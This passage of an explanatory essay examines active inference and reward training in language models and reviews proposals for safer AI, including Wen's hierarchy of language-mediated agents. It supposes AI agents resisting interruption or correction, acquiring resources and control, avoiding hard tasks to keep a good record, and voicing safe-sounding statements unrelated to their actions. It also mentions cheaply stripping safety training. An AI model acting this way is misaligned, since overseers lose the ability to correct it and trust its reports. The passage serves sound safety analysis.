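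Rewards do encourage one kind of steering. Pretraining corrects the model token by token, whereas a reward for a whole answer also gives early tokens credit for what follows them. The 2022 work on steering tested for this in early OpenAI models. The researchers asked the models to choose at random between two options, labeled A and B, one of which contained offensive or false statements. Three of four fine-tuned models tended to avoid the label of the offensive option, unlike the models that were only pretrained.

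The researchers later realized that this didn't prove the models were planning ahead. A model could have avoided the letter because it stood next to offensive text in the question. Most of the fine-tuned models had also learned from highly rated examples rather than from rewards.

Kulveit's later remarks to Filan fit this division between prediction and reward. He agreed that a model with only pretraining has nothing like an animal's fixed expectation of a body temperature near 37 degrees. It might move reality slightly toward what it learned, but it has no particular state to maintain. Fine-tuning fixes some of its expectations, such as what a helpful assistant would say.

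Filan objected that people could remove a large model's safety training for less than $100, so the expectations it instilled could hardly be fundamental. Kulveit agreed that they are shallower than a human's, because a person builds her whole model of the world around her bodily needs, while developers add a language model's goals at the end. Years of heavier reward training may have made these expectations deeper, but that depth would come from the rewards.

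Developers also pass behavior from one model to the next deliberately. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies that run their models on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful attempts and train later models on them. A model's outputs therefore shape its successors, but the companies select those outputs for correctness, which favors behavior that earns the reward over behavior that is easy to predict.

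### Active inference as a route to safer AI

Some researchers see active inference as a solution to AI safety. Da Costa and colleagues describe it as a recipe for safe decision-making, because an agent's world model and preferences explain everything it does. That would help someone who can read the world model, but for an agent as complex as a language model, finding out what the world model contains is most of the problem.

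*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends building actions into predictive models, partly for safety. It describes each area of the cortex as both predicting the result of an action and helping to choose one. Kulveit and colleagues expected a similar change to language models to make them more like agents, and regarded it as a source of risk.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that her model of the world assigns to what she observes. On this view, an AI system is aligned with her if its behavior is probable under that model. Under this proposal, such a system would also be cautious, for instance by asking questions before acting on an unclear request.

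The definition has the same problem that Klein raised about hunger in a dark room, because a person's model contains both what she expects and what she prefers. Suppose a woman with chronic pain expects to be in pain on 90% of days. Under her forecasts, a painful day scores ln 0.9, or −0.105, and a day without pain scores ln 0.1, or −2.303, so an AI system that maximized this score would leave her in pain. Under a preference distribution that gives pain a probability of 0.05, a painful day scores −2.996 and a day without pain scores −0.051, so the system would help her. The system therefore needs to distinguish her preferences from her expectations. It would also have to avoid changing her preferences, since it could raise her score by persuading her to want less.

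*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. Language models would serve as the components of an active-inference agent, with beliefs and preferences written in ordinary English so that people can read and change them. The agents would form a hierarchy in which higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top and some safety constraints that no agent could change. Wen reports no experiments but plans to test the design on a set of abstract visual puzzles.

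Wen suggests that managing agents might give work to agents with a record of low free energy, meaning those that outcomes have rarely surprised. An agent could earn such a record by accepting only easy puzzles, which would be its dark room. If every available agent struggles with a new kind of puzzle, the manager spreads the work among several of them, but an agent that can choose its tasks could still avoid hard puzzles.

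The agent in the boiler example stopped seeking control because being comfortable more often than it preferred counted against it. One of Wen's sample preferences asks for simple solutions "with 95% confidence". Any reader, including a language model, will take 95% as a minimum and will not count 99% as a failure. Wen's agents rank their plans by reasoning in words, so they could lose the limit on control-seeking that comes from matching a distribution. The unchangeable safety constraints would act as very strict preferences, and an agent with a strict preference has the most to gain from extra control.

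Wen expects the agents to develop strategies for getting resources and preserving themselves, and relies on written preferences and records to keep these strategies in check. Wen also claims that avoiding surprise makes an agent more willing to accept correction. This depends on the agent's preferences, because an agent that strongly prefers to finish its task would find an interruption surprising and have a reason to prevent it. Wen acknowledges the further risk that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little to do with what it does.
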